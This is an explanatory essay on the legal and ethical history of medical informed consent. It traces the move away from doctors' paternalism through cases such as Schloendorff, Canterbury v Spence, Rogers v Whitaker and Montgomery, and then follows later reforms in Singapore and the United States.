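# Informed Consent: Why Doctors Who Know More Must Still Let Patients Decide, and Whether the Rule Survives a Larger Gap in Knowledge

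## From "doctor knows best" to the patient's consent

Informed consent is the rule in medical law and ethics that a doctor needs a patient's permission before treating them, and that the permission counts only if the patient has first heard what matters to the decision. The rule covers adults who can decide for themselves. With a few exceptions, the doctor has to stop if such a patient refuses, even if every other doctor in the hospital would go ahead.

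Plato would have found this odd. He wrote in the *Republic* that a sick man has to go to the physician, and that people who want good government should likewise go to someone who is able to govern. He was arguing against democracy, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* applies the comparison to medicine. One standard defence of democracy against Plato uses the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that if each voter is a little more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters judge independently, the majority of a very large crowd is almost certain to be right. The theorem doesn't support letting one patient, usually without medical training, veto what a group of specialists recommends, and if anything it favours the specialists.

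In Plato's *Statesman*, the main speaker says that a physician is a physician whether he cures us "against our will or with our will", so long as he works from knowledge and leaves us healthier. If a skilled doctor forces a patient into the better treatment, the patient may have other complaints, but he cannot call the treatment unscientific. Plato's *Laws* contrasts slave doctors, who give their slave patients orders "like a tyrant" and hurry off to the next case, with the doctor of free men, who questions the patient and his friends, teaches him what he can, and does not prescribe until he has convinced him. This is close to consent, but Plato recommends it as the better way of getting people well. He does not say in this passage what the doctor should do if persuasion fails, and the *Statesman* allows force.

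Informed consent is permission for an intervention that a person gives voluntarily, with capacity, and after being told what matters to the decision. Capacity is the legal threshold a person must meet to make a given decision. Medical paternalism means a doctor deciding for a patient, or withholding information to steer the patient, for the patient's own good. Deference means leaving the final decision to another person while remaining free to disagree, advise and argue. For example, a surgeon defers to a patient who refuses an operation if she tells him twice that she thinks he is making a terrible mistake and then cancels it.

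### Concealment as good practice

For a long time many doctors thought a good physician should tell patients little. The text usually cited for this view is Hippocratic. *Truth Telling in Culturally Diverse World* (Jotkowitz, Glick and Guzendheit, 2023) quotes its advice to conceal "most things from the patient while you are attending him", on the ground that many patients have got worse after hearing their prognosis. The advice comes from *Decorum*, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes it to the Hippocratic Oath.

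*Decorum* may be poor evidence for what Greek doctors of Hippocrates' time believed. *Hippocrates and informed consent* (2009), an essay in *The Lancet*, notes that scholars have dated the work to the early Christian era and consider its text badly corrupted. Medical writings from around 400 BC give different advice. One treatise counts it as an error not to tell a dying patient that he will die, and another recommends accurate forecasts because they bring in customers. These texts also advise holding back a prognosis early in an illness, but this looks more like caution about being wrong than concealment, much as a doctor today waits for the biopsy. The essay makes a good case that the Greeks were more candid than their reputation suggests, but a weaker one that they practised consent, since telling a patient what will happen to him is different from asking his permission.

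Whether or not Greek doctors followed the advice to conceal, later doctors took it seriously. The American physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1883 that patients had no more right to all the truth a doctor knew than to all the medicine in his saddlebag. But Worthington Hooker, another nineteenth-century physician whom Jotkowitz and colleagues cite, denied that the truth did the harm doctors feared and thought lying to patients was wrong in any case.

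Surveys from the mid-twentieth century suggest that American doctors usually did not tell cancer patients their diagnosis. In 1961 Donald Oken published a survey of doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, and about 90% of them preferred not to tell. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, an article on Saudi practice, gives Oken's sample as 219 physicians and also reports two earlier American surveys. In 1953, 31% of 442 Philadelphia doctors said they always told their patients, and in 1960 the figure was 16% of 5,000 physicians. These numbers do not show a trend because the questions differed ("always tell" is a stricter standard than "prefer to tell").

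The public was less supportive of keeping a cancer diagnosis from the patient. In 1948, interviewers for the American Cancer Society asked 1,244 adults whether a person with cancer should be told, and 63% gave a clear yes. Repeat surveys found 64% in 1955 and 60% in 1962.

Oken's doctors said they had learned their policy from experience. But his further questions suggested that they seemed to be acting on emotional and personal grounds they already held, according to a summary of the study on CancerNetwork, a website for oncologists. Even those who did tell patients their diagnosis often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy". This makes the old practice harder to defend as expertise. Whether bad news kills patients is a medical question that doctors could have tried to answer, but their confidence seems to have come from something other than medical evidence.

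By 1977 the answer had reversed. That year Novack and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 members of a university hospital's medical staff, and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979). The response rate of 38% is low, and doctors who favoured telling may have been more likely to reply. But even if all 435 who did not reply favoured silence, the share in favour of telling would still be about 37%, against roughly 10% in Chicago. The two surveys also covered different kinds of hospital staff, which this calculation can't correct for, but a reversal this large is hard to explain away.

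The reasons for this change are less clear. The doctors in 1977 again named clinical experience as the main influence, but they put more weight than their predecessors on what they had learned in medical school and hospital training. *The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade*, a study of models of the doctor–patient relationship, calls the causes of paternalism's decline notoriously difficult to pin down. The courts were changing the law in the same decades, and it is hard to say which change drove the other.

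### Touching without permission

A doctor who ignores a patient's right to decide can commit either of two legal wrongs, battery or negligence. Battery, which came first, is touching a person without consent. To prove it, the patient does not have to show that the doctor was careless, or even that the operation went badly. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which here means carelessly failing to inform a patient who agreed to the treatment.

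Mary Schloendorff entered New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach complaint, and the house physician found a lump. By her account, the doctors told her that they could not identify it without examining her under ether. She agreed to the examination but said there must be no operation, and she repeated this to the night nurse and to the doctor who gave her the gas. While she was unconscious, the surgeons removed a tumour. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost several fingers. The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her account, but because the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital, the appeal court had to take it as true.

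The most famous line on informed consent comes from Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion in the New York Court of Appeals case *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914). He wrote that an adult of sound mind has the right to decide "what shall be done with his own body", so a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. He allowed an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait.

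Schloendorff lost her suit against the hospital. Cardozo held that a charitable hospital did not have to pay for the wrongs of its doctors, who were independent professionals. He also did not share the modern belief in disclosure. In the same opinion he wrote that some patients should not hear about a planned operation until shortly before it, since discussing it at midnight "might cause needless and even harmful agitation". The Louisiana State University Law Center notes that earlier cases had already required consent, and that the consent Cardozo had in mind was not yet informed consent. A surgeon had to obtain permission for the operation, but the rule did not require that the patient understand its dangers.

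Cardozo's phrase "sound mind" corresponds to what lawyers now call capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person has capacity if they can understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a choice. The law presumes that adults have capacity, so anyone who claims that a patient lacks it has to prove it. The test is a threshold, so the patient only has to do these things well enough to make the decision at hand. Almost every patient would do them less well than the doctor, but that has no legal effect.

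### Failing to tell

Battery law works well when a surgeon removes a tumour after the patient has forbidden it, but poorly when a patient agreed to an operation without knowing that it might paralyse him, because he did consent to being touched.

That was roughly Martin Salgo's position. He was 55 and had severe leg cramps, and a Stanford surgeon, Frank Gerbode, suspected a blockage in his aorta. To locate it, the hospital's doctors put a needle through Salgo's back into the artery, injected a contrast fluid and took X-rays. Gerbode had told him that his condition was serious and had outlined the procedure, but had not explained all the possibilities. Salgo woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*, the California Court of Appeal's 1957 decision, records that a jury awarded him $250,000, which the trial judge cut to $213,355. The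 appeal court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had wrongly instructed the jury to infer negligence from what had happened.

*Salgo*, the founding case of informed consent, is thus another in which the patient did not keep the verdict, but the court's discussion of the duty to disclose lasted. According to *Martin Salgo and the Dawn of Patient Autonomy*, the opinion introduced the term "informed consent" into the law. The legal scholar Jay Katz, quoted in the LSU Law Center's *Informed Consent*, dated this kind of litigation from *Salgo* because the court seemed to accept for the first time that a doctor might be liable for withholding important information beyond the nature of the procedure.

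Meisel (1977), in *The Expansion of Liability for Medical Accidents*, gives a less high-minded explanation for the new duty. Some injuries happen however careful the surgeon is. In one of his examples, about 2% of thyroid removals damage the nerves of the larynx and leave the patient without a voice, even though no one made a mistake. Under ordinary negligence law these patients got nothing, while patients with the same injury from a careless surgeon could recover large sums. A duty to warn let them sue a surgeon who had operated properly but had never mentioned the risk. Meisel thought that courts were using informed consent to compensate injured patients, and he worried that this would undermine the doctrine's other purposes. The two explanations are compatible, since a judge can believe in the patient's right to decide and also feel sorry for the plaintiff.

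Once doctors had a duty to inform patients, courts had to decide how much information was enough. In *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), Irma Natanson sued over injuries caused by cobalt radiation she received after a mastectomy for breast cancer. The Kansas Supreme Court held that a doctor must explain a proposed treatment and its hazards, but only as fully as a reasonable medical practitioner would in the same circumstances. This rule, known as the professional standard, gave patients a right to information but let the medical profession decide how much they received.

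It also created a practical problem, because a patient who complained of an incomplete warning would usually need a doctor to testify that other doctors would have said more. Three years earlier, the California Court of Appeal had described how hard it was to get doctors to testify against each other, and had used the phrase "conspiracy of silence". Meisel calls the informed consent law of the 1960s "a paper tiger".

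### The professional standard in Britain

English law adopted the professional standard independently, in the same year as *Salgo*. John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy and complained, among other things, that nobody had warned him of the danger. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he had followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in that field accepted as proper.

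The Bolam test makes sense as a rule about treatment, because competent doctors disagree and a judge is badly placed to decide which of them is right. It gives stranger results when applied to disclosure. A doctor who doesn't tell a patient about a risk is not negligent if some responsible group of doctors would also have kept quiet, even if another equally responsible group would have mentioned it.

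The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took up that application in *Sidaway* (1985). Amy Sidaway had surgery on her spine to relieve persistent pain and suffered spinal cord damage, a small risk of the operation. She said her surgeon had never told her about that risk. All five judges rejected her claim, but for very different reasons. The UK Supreme Court went through those reasons one by one in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) before abandoning the professional standard for advice about risks.

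Lord Diplock applied the Bolam test without qualification. He thought that choosing which risks to mention was as much an exercise of medical skill as choosing the treatment, and that an unrequested warning could only put the patient off treatment that would do them good. He accepted that a judge, as a highly educated man, would naturally want to know all the risks before deciding, but said that such a patient could ask and the doctor would no doubt tell him.

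Lord Bridge, with whom Lord Keith agreed, also left disclosure mainly to clinical judgement, but he said a court could overrule medical opinion where a risk, such as a 10% chance of a stroke, was so obviously necessary to an informed choice that no prudent doctor would leave it out. He also said that a doctor must answer a patient's specific questions truthfully, and as fully as the patient wants. Lord Templeman did not rely on the Bolam test. He thought patients should have enough information to reach a balanced judgement, even though they were free to make an unbalanced one.

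The UK Supreme Court later criticized the exception for patients who ask, since patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it. The court also endorsed an objection from the High Court of Australia. If medical opinion settles what a patient should be told, a question from the patient should make no difference, because it does not change medical opinion. So if asking does make a difference, the patient's wish to know must have mattered all along.

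Lord Scarman started from the patient's right to decide, which he called a basic human right. Doctors care about health and the relief of pain, but a patient may have other "circumstances, objectives, and values", never mentioned to the doctor, that reasonably lead to a different choice. He therefore concluded that doctors had a duty to warn of material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant. A doctor could stay silent if he reasonably believed that the warning would damage the patient's health. Medical witnesses would still tell the court how likely a risk was and how bad the injury would be, but the judge would decide whether the patient should have been warned.

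Lord Scarman also dismissed the appeal, because Sidaway had not proved that her risk was material. His speech was therefore not strictly a dissent, though people sometimes call it one. He disagreed with his colleagues about who should set the standard, and his answer came largely from *Canterbury v Spence*, an American decision of 1972.

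## Canterbury and Montgomery: who decides what a patient must be told

### A one per cent risk

Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI clerk-typist when, in December 1958, he developed severe pain between his shoulder blades. Two general practitioners failed to relieve it, so he went to William Spence, a neurosurgeon in Washington. An X-ray showed nothing, but a test with dye in the spinal column showed something irregular near the fourth thoracic vertebra, and Spence suspected a ruptured disc. He told Canterbury he would need a laminectomy, an operation that removes the back part of a vertebra. Canterbury did not object or ask what it involved.

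His mother, a widow in Cyclone, West Virginia, did ask. Spence told her over the telephone that the operation was no more serious than any other and that she did not need to come. She came anyway, but arrived after the surgery and signed a consent form then. The next day, the staff left Canterbury alone to urinate, and he slipped off the side of his bed. Within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. A second operation restored some movement, but at the trial nine years later he still walked on crutches and was incontinent.

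At that trial Spence testified that about 1% of laminectomies lead to paralysis even without a fall, which he called "a very slight possibility". He thought it bad practice to tell patients about the risk, because the warning might put them off surgery they needed and the fright might spoil the result. The judge directed verdicts for Spence and the hospital instead of letting the jury decide. Canterbury had offered no evidence of what other surgeons told their patients, and under the professional standard his complaint about disclosure would normally have failed without it.

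In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ordered a new trial. The court had no precedent of its own on the point, so Judge Spottswood Robinson reasoned from first principles. He began with Cardozo's line about an adult's right to decide what happens to his own body. A patient does not really exercise that right unless he can weigh the options and their dangers. Most patients know little medicine and have only their doctor to learn from, so the doctor has to tell them. He has to do so without being asked, because patients may be confused, overawed, frightened or ashamed, and few would know what to ask.

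This reasoning establishes a duty to disclose, but not how much doctors must disclose. Most American courts that recognized the duty at the time tied it to whatever doctors customarily disclosed. Robinson doubted that any such custom existed, because patients vary too much and a surgeon who testifies to a custom of silence may only be describing what he would do himself. He also argued that courts hold doctors to a special standard because of their special abilities, so that standard should apply only when they are using those abilities. A neurosurgeon is needed to say how often laminectomies cause paralysis, but often not to judge whether a 19-year-old typist would want to know about that risk.

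Robinson therefore measured disclosure by what the patient needs in order to decide. Under his test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position, so far as the doctor knows or should know that position, would be likely to consider it significant, alone or together with other risks, in deciding whether to forgo the treatment. He rejected "full" disclosure because no doctor can go through every remote hazard. He also rejected a rule based on whatever the individual patient would have thought important, because doctors cannot read minds and would be judged in hindsight.

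A risk can have "significance", and so be material, even if it would not have changed the patient's decision by itself, since two risks together may change a decision that neither would change alone. The doctor must also cover the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment, but need not mention dangers that everyone knows about, such as infection after surgery.

According to the D.C. Circuit, a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to explain has done his duty even if the patient does not fully understand. The doctor does not have to provide "a short medical education". Robinson thought, though he gave no data, that only an exceptional patient would be unable to follow a plain account "at least in a rough way".

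Under the new rule, a court would still need medical witnesses to say what the risks were and what had caused the injury, but not whether a reasonable patient would care about those risks. Canterbury's claim could proceed because he did not need medical testimony on that last question.

The court sent the case back, holding that a jury could find, but did not have to, that surgeons must disclose a 1% risk of paralysis. Canterbury lost again. His obituary in the Valley News gives one likely reason: between the trials he had chosen to have another laminectomy for new back pain, which seemed to weaken his claim that he would have refused the first had he known the risk. Alan Meisel, a law professor who later interviewed him, pointed out that the second operation was less risky for Canterbury because he was already paralysed. Until that interview, about a decade before he died, Canterbury did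 not know how influential his case had become.

### The particular patient

Canterbury's test depends on what a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant, so it leaves a gap for patients who care about something that most people would not. Australian judges filled that gap twenty years later.

Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since an injury at the age of nine. Nearly forty years later, while preparing to return to paid work, she had her eyes examined and was referred to an ophthalmic surgeon, Christopher Rogers. He told her that operating on the right eye would improve its appearance and probably restore significant sight. He operated in August 1984, but the eye did not improve. Her left eye then developed sympathetic ophthalmia, an inflammation that can follow damage to the other eye, and she lost all sight in it.

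The chance of this was about 1 in 14,000, or slightly more for someone with an old penetrating injury. Rogers said it had not occurred to him to mention it. Some reputable doctors testified that they would have warned her, and others that they would not have. Under the Bolam test, the testimony of the second group would have been enough for Rogers's defence.

Whitaker had questioned her surgeon "incessantly" about complications. The day before surgery she asked whether her good eye could be covered to protect it, and a hospital note recorded her fear that the surgeon would operate on the wrong eye. She never asked whether an operation on the right eye could damage the left. Some doctors held that the surgeon had to mention sympathetic ophthalmia only if she asked that exact question, an opinion the judges called "curious".

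In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia upheld Whitaker's award of $808,564.38 and ruled that a risk is material if it meets either of two tests. The first is essentially *Canterbury*'s test of what would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position. The second, which was new, is met if the doctor is aware, or reasonably should be, that this particular patient would be likely to attach significance to the risk.

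Whitaker won on the second limb, partly because of how the case was argued. The trial judge was not satisfied that proper practice required warning a patient who showed no wish for information, and Whitaker did not challenge that finding. The High Court of Australia hinted that she could have, since a reasonable person with one good eye would worry about losing it through an elective operation. That seems right, so her case is a poor illustration of the rule it created.

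The Parliament of Singapore's *Civil Law (Amendment) Bill* (2020) gives the example of a patient considering a knee replacement who has an unusual horror of dry skin. The surgery can, in rare cases, leave the skin slightly dry, and hardly any other patient would need to be told. A doctor who knows about this patient's horror must mention the risk, even if he thinks the worry is silly.

The second limb helps only patients whose concerns the doctor knows about or should have noticed. In *Rosenberg v Percival* (2001), one judge of the High Court of Australia cautioned against dismissing this limb too quickly because a patient had not asked certain kinds of questions. The court accepted that medical practice would often be the main evidence available, and sometimes the only evidence, but said that judges rather than the doctor's colleagues decide what the duty contains.

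The Australian judges disliked the phrase "informed consent" because it suggests that a patient who was not warned of a risk never consented at all. Whitaker knew in broad terms what Rogers was going to do, so she had consented, and her claim was in negligence, not battery.

### Nadine Montgomery's baby

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery was due to have her first child at a hospital in Lanarkshire, Scotland. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with much of their weight around the shoulders. The main danger in such births is shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders get stuck. The risk for diabetic mothers is 9–10%, and her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, accepted that this was high.

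Staff can usually deal with shoulder dystocia, and in about 70% of cases they free the baby by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. If that fails, the doctor may try pushing the head back in for an emergency caesarean, or cutting through the joint at the front of the pelvis. About 11% of mothers with dystocia haemorrhage and 3.8% have the most severe kind of tear. According to the evidence, the baby has about a 0.2% risk of nerve damage in the arm, and a risk of under 0.1% of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped cord. The UK Supreme Court appears to give the baby's risks for births where dystocia has already happened. If so, they would be roughly ten times smaller across all diabetic mothers.

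McLellan told Montgomery that the baby was larger than usual but did not mention dystocia. She testified that she spent little or no time discussing it with patients, because the risk of grave harm was very small and, if she raised it, "most women" would say they would rather have a caesarean. She believed that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. She also agreed that Montgomery would have asked for a caesarean if told of the risk, and would have been given one.

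Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. But she had not asked "specifically about exact risks", so McLellan did not think she had to discuss them. Lord Diplock had expected educated patients to ask for whatever they wanted to know. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were general practitioners.

McLellan would have offered a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She estimated 3.9 kilograms, but for a date five days before the planned delivery, and she accepted in court that the correct estimate would have been over 4. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. His shoulders stuck, and he was delivered twelve minutes after his head appeared. During that time the cord was squeezed and he was short of oxygen. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, and the delivery also paralysed one arm.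 A planned caesarean would have prevented both injuries.

The Scottish courts followed *Sidaway* and rejected the claim. They found that responsible doctors would also have kept quiet, and that the chance of severe injury was too small for Lord Bridge's exception to apply. In 2015 all seven justices of the UK Supreme Court disagreed.

### What the justices decided

Lord Kerr and Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, thought the old rule no longer suited medicine. They accepted that it made sense if restoring health overrides everything else, because doctors should then control what patients are told, just as they control treatment. But patients now hold rights and behave like consumers, and managers and budgets help to determine which treatments are on offer. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, told them to work in partnership with patients, and had given broadly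 similar guidance in 1998, before Montgomery's pregnancy. No one had mentioned that guidance to the Scottish courts.

The justices' main argument in Montgomery was that finding out what risks an operation carries is a matter of medical skill, but deciding whether to tell the patient about them is not purely a medical decision, because the patient has the right to decide which risks to run and may do so for non-medical reasons. The Bolam test suits disagreements about surgical technique. But when two groups of doctors disagree about how much to tell patients, they are usually disagreeing about how much respect patients deserve, and the justices saw no reason to let each doctor settle that for himself.

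In Montgomery, the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to ensure that the patient knows of any material risks in the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternative or variant treatments. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or reasonably ought to know that this patient probably would. The first part of this test came from Lord Scarman, and the second from Australian law.

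The duty involves a conversation, so a doctor does not fulfil it by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by routinely collecting a signature. A patient who would rather not hear about the risks can say so, and the doctor then need not discuss them.

The justices also answered objections to their rule. Some doctors have little time for discussion, but the justices replied that the General Medical Council already expected it and that a legal duty would make hurried doctors stop and have it. This reply supports having the discussion but doesn't give doctors more time for it. The justices also addressed the worry about lawsuits, arguing that patients who knowingly accept a risk may be less likely to sue than patients who relied on a doctor. This is plausible, but they cited no evidence for it. They conceded that the outcomes of cases would become harder to predict and accepted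 this as a consequence of protecting patients. Their "more fundamental" answer to these objections was that "respect for the dignity of patients requires no less".

Lady Hale agreed. She also thought that negligence law protects a person's freedom to decide what happens to her body as well as the body itself. The lower courts had concentrated on the baby and neglected what the mother might go through. Since a pregnant woman has to give birth either vaginally or by caesarean, a doctor can't sensibly discuss one without the other, at least where vaginal birth carries a heightened risk.

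Lady Hale was also suspicious of McLellan's reason for silence. The claim that caesareans are not in mothers' interests seemed to her to be a judgement that vaginal birth is morally better. Doctors must respect a woman's choice to accept extra danger for the sake of a natural birth, and Lady Hale saw no good reason why they should not also respect a choice to give up natural birth to avoid the danger. The patient could not force a doctor to provide treatment that the doctor thought futile or inappropriate, but she could insist on the information. Lady Hale admitted that the court had only extracts from the evidence, so she may have been unfair to McLellan. Her legal point holds either way, because doctors have no special expertise to support a value judgement.

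### Why a percentage does not settle it

Courts have not applied a fixed cutoff, such as 1%, to decide which risks doctors must disclose. The older American results in the table below come from a footnote in *Canterbury*.

| Undisclosed risk | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocia (*Montgomery*) | 9–10% | Disclosure required |
| Death, paralysis or other injury (*Bowers v Talmage*) | 3% | Disclosure required |
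| Loss of an eye (*Yeates v Harms*) | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| Loss of hearing (*Scott v Wilson*) | 1% | Disclosure required |
| Paralysis (*Canterbury*) | About 1% | Question for the jury |
| Perforated oesophagus (*Starnes v Taylor*) | 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 | Doctor not liable |
| Blindness in the only good eye (*Rogers*) | About 1 in 14,000 | Disclosure required |
| Aplastic anaemia (*Stottlemire v Cawood*) | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

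The table is an imperfect test of the patient-based rule because Kansas used the professional standard in *Yeates*. Still, any cut-off low enough to protect Whitaker would require doctors to give every other patient a very long list of hazards.

The UK Supreme Court said that the importance of a risk depends not only on its size but also on the nature of the harm, its effect on the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and the alternatives and their risks. Canterbury, who was 19, risked living with paralysis for decades. The benefit was relief from pain that was severe but, as far as anyone knew, not immediately life-threatening. There was no emergency, so he could have waited or sought another opinion. A reasonable person in his position would very probably have wanted to know about the 1% risk. If he had needed the operation to survive the week, that risk would have mattered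 much less to his decision, though a surgeon would still be wise to mention it.

The size of the risk in Montgomery depends on which event is counted. The Scottish courts counted severe injury to the baby and got a tiny number. The Supreme Court counted dystocia itself, a frightening emergency for the mother even when the baby is unharmed, and got 9–10%. Defining the harm narrowly enough will usually produce a small percentage. The risks of the alternative matter too. On the evidence, a planned caesarean carried an extremely small risk for the mother and almost none for the baby. When a patient can avoid a danger at so little risk, even a much smaller chance of it is worth knowing about. As Lady Hale noted, caesareans once saved babies but endangered their mothers. A woman weighing the same 9–10% in those days might reasonably have chosen differently.

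McLellan's testimony should have made materiality easy to decide. She withheld the risk because she expected women to act on it, which is strong evidence that they would find it significant. The same reasoning applies to Spence, who feared that disclosing the risk would put patients off surgery.

Some patients might overreact to some risks, and a defender of either doctor could say that a reasonable person would have given the risk less weight. But McLellan thought that any diabetic woman told of the risk would choose a caesarean, which was about as safe as surgery gets. Calling that choice unreasonable seems to mean little more than that the doctor would have chosen otherwise.

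### The right to decide and the ability to understand

*Montgomery* contains two ideas, and it matters which of them supports the result. The first is that an adult of sound mind has the right to decide which treatment to undergo. The second is the factual claim that modern patients can understand medical matters. In paragraph 76 the justices pointed to the internet, patient support groups, hospital leaflets, and laws that require information sheets with medicines on the assumption that ordinary people can read them. They called it "manifestly untenable" to base the law on the assumption that patients are ignorant and incapable of understanding.

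The holding in *Montgomery* is based on the patient's right to decide. In paragraph 87 the justices stated that right first, then said that the doctor is "therefore" under a duty to disclose. Paragraph 82 likewise describes the duty as the counterpart of the patient's right. The claim about modern patients in paragraph 76 is less central. It rebuts one reason the judges in *Sidaway* gave for medical control of disclosure, which was how little patients knew.

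*Canterbury* is good evidence for this reading, because Robinson and the British justices reached almost the same rule from nearly opposite pictures of the patient. Robinson wrote that the average patient has "little or no understanding of the medical arts" and depends almost completely on the doctor, and he treated this as a reason for disclosure. The British justices thought patients were better informed. If the rule depended on how much patients know, the two courts' rules should have differed more.

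Both courts still treated the patient's understanding as relevant. The patients Robinson describes know little about medicine but can follow a plain explanation. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed wanted the law to treat patients, "so far as possible", as adults who can understand that treatment is uncertain and may go wrong, and they required doctors to make the information comprehensible. Both decisions are therefore consistent with a large gap in knowledge, and for Robinson that gap is the reason doctors must speak. A patient who could not follow even the best explanation would be a harder case. That patient might still have the right to decide, but disclosure would do much less to help them use it.

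### How far the rule has travelled

*Montgomery* changed English law less than its fame suggests. Lower courts in England had been moving away from the Bolam test for disclosure since at least 1999, when the Court of Appeal said in *Pearce* that doctors should normally mention a significant risk that would affect a reasonable patient's judgement. The Scottish courts had not followed them. Canada's Supreme Court had adopted the patient-based standard in 1980, 35 years before *Montgomery*.

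The patient-based standard began in the United States, but American jurisdictions have never agreed on it. Hall (2024), in *Informed Consent in the Restatement of Medical Malpractice*, reports that they split almost in half between it and the professional standard, with no clear trend. Hall helped write the medical malpractice volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third*, whose drafting ended with a vote of the institute's members in 2024. Restatements summarize American law, and Kaye and Appelbaum (2025), in *Medical Malpractice*, note that courts often cite them but do not have to follow them. The volume's drafters first tried to blend the two standards. When their advisers disliked the result, the drafters set out both in the final draft without choosing between them.

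Hall thinks the choice between the two standards may matter less than it used to. If doctors have come to believe that patients should decide, then a rule based on what doctors consider acceptable will require much the same disclosure as a rule based on what patients want. Under the Restatement's version of the professional standard, doctors must also at least answer relevant questions truthfully and share information they know the patient reasonably wants. Hall admits that the convergence is "somewhat speculative" and partly a hope. He also cites early studies that found few differences in how doctors talked to patients under the two standards. Those studies fit his view, but they would also fit if neither rule had much effect on what doctors say.

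Kohn (2024), in *Informed Consent in the New Restatement on Medical Malpractice*, is less hopeful. An adviser on the project, she sees a slow movement towards the patient-based standard, "two steps forward, one and a half back perhaps", and fears the Restatement may stall it by treating both rules as equally good. As evidence that doctors have not embraced patients' choices as fully as the drafters suppose, she points to trainees who practise pelvic examinations on unconscious women without their consent. This shows that professional acceptance is a poor safeguard in at least one area, but not which way the states are moving. Hall's account of that is better supported, since the drafters looked at how the states' highest courts had ruled and Kohn offers no count.

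Where *Canterbury* does apply, lawyers still disagree about what it covers besides medical risks. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a student article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that doctors should tell patients when an AI system meaningfully shaped a diagnosis, because a reasonable patient would want to know. The article compares this with cases in which another surgeon stepped in or a trainee took part. The argument has some force, but Robinson was writing about hazards and alternatives, and Hall lists disclosure of facts about the provider among the questions courts have not clearly resolved.

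Singapore adopted the patient-based standard and then partly reversed it. In 2017, its Court of Appeal moved to a version of the *Montgomery* test because, according to the Singapore Medical Association (2021), judges regarded the old test as too "doctor-centric". A disciplinary tribunal then fined a doctor $100,000 for failing to explain the risks of a fairly routine steroid injection. A higher court overturned the conviction in 2019, but by then some doctors had admitted to practising defensively. According to *A healthcare professional's duty to advise*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, the government wanted a test that would both protect patients' autonomy and let the profession regulate itself. The new law, section 37 of the Civil Law Act, took effect on 1 July 2022.

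Like the Bolam test, section 37 protects a doctor if a respectable body of medical opinion accepts what he did and that opinion is logical. But a court may rely on the opinion only if that opinion would require doctors to give patients the information a reasonable person in their circumstances would need, along with anything the doctor knows or ought to know is material to the particular patient. The opinion may support withholding such information only with reasonable justification. In one of the statute's illustrations, a doctor does not mention risks because they would dissuade the patient from a procedure the doctor thinks is in the patient's best interests. That reason alone is not a justification, so neither Spence nor McLellan could have relied on it.

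The retreat is narrower than it looks. Medical witnesses are central again, and a patient's unusual concerns count only if the patient raised them or they should be apparent from the medical records. But Whitaker would probably still win. In a similar illustration in the statute, when a patient says they are worried about paralysis after a flu vaccination, the doctor must mention a very rare complication even if the patient didn't name it. It is unclear how judges will apply these rules. Tan and Gunasekaran, in *Understanding Section 37's Impact on the Duty to Advise*, found significant uncertainty about doctors' liability two years after the law took effect.

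Whether a doctor needs consent for a step in treatment can depend on whether that step counts as a separate decision. In *Cheng Shi Ying Cherissa v Khoo Chong Kiat*, a 2025 Singapore case, a patient complained that her doctor had not obtained her informed consent for several steps during childbirth, including an episiotomy, a cut that widens the vaginal opening. The baby's head was already crowning and there were signs of distress. The High Court held that doctors do not need formal consent for an episiotomy, which it considered a routine part of vaginal delivery, and that asking before every step would be impractical. According to Kennedys, the court thought that telling her beforehand would have been good but that failing to do so was not negligent.

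When Shani Brown arrived at a Mississippi hospital in 2018, she signed a form agreeing to possible surgical interventions. During labour her doctor said she was going to perform an episiotomy, and according to the legal filing Brown answered, "Please don't cut me." The doctor cut her without telling her why. Paffenroth (2026), in *Mississippi Supreme Court raises bar for patients to sue*, reports that the state's highest court dismissed her case in August 2026, and that experts expect the decision to make similar suits harder and more expensive to bring. Brown had withdrawn her permission, so her complaint did not depend on how much the doctor had told her about the risks. It is closer to what Mary Schloendorff said had happened to her in 1908.

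## Refusing treatment against medical advice

Mary Schloendorff and Shani Brown each said that a doctor had cut her after she refused. Neither woman's refusal seemed likely to kill her. Other patients refuse treatment that will probably save their lives, and English law requires doctors to respect those refusals too.

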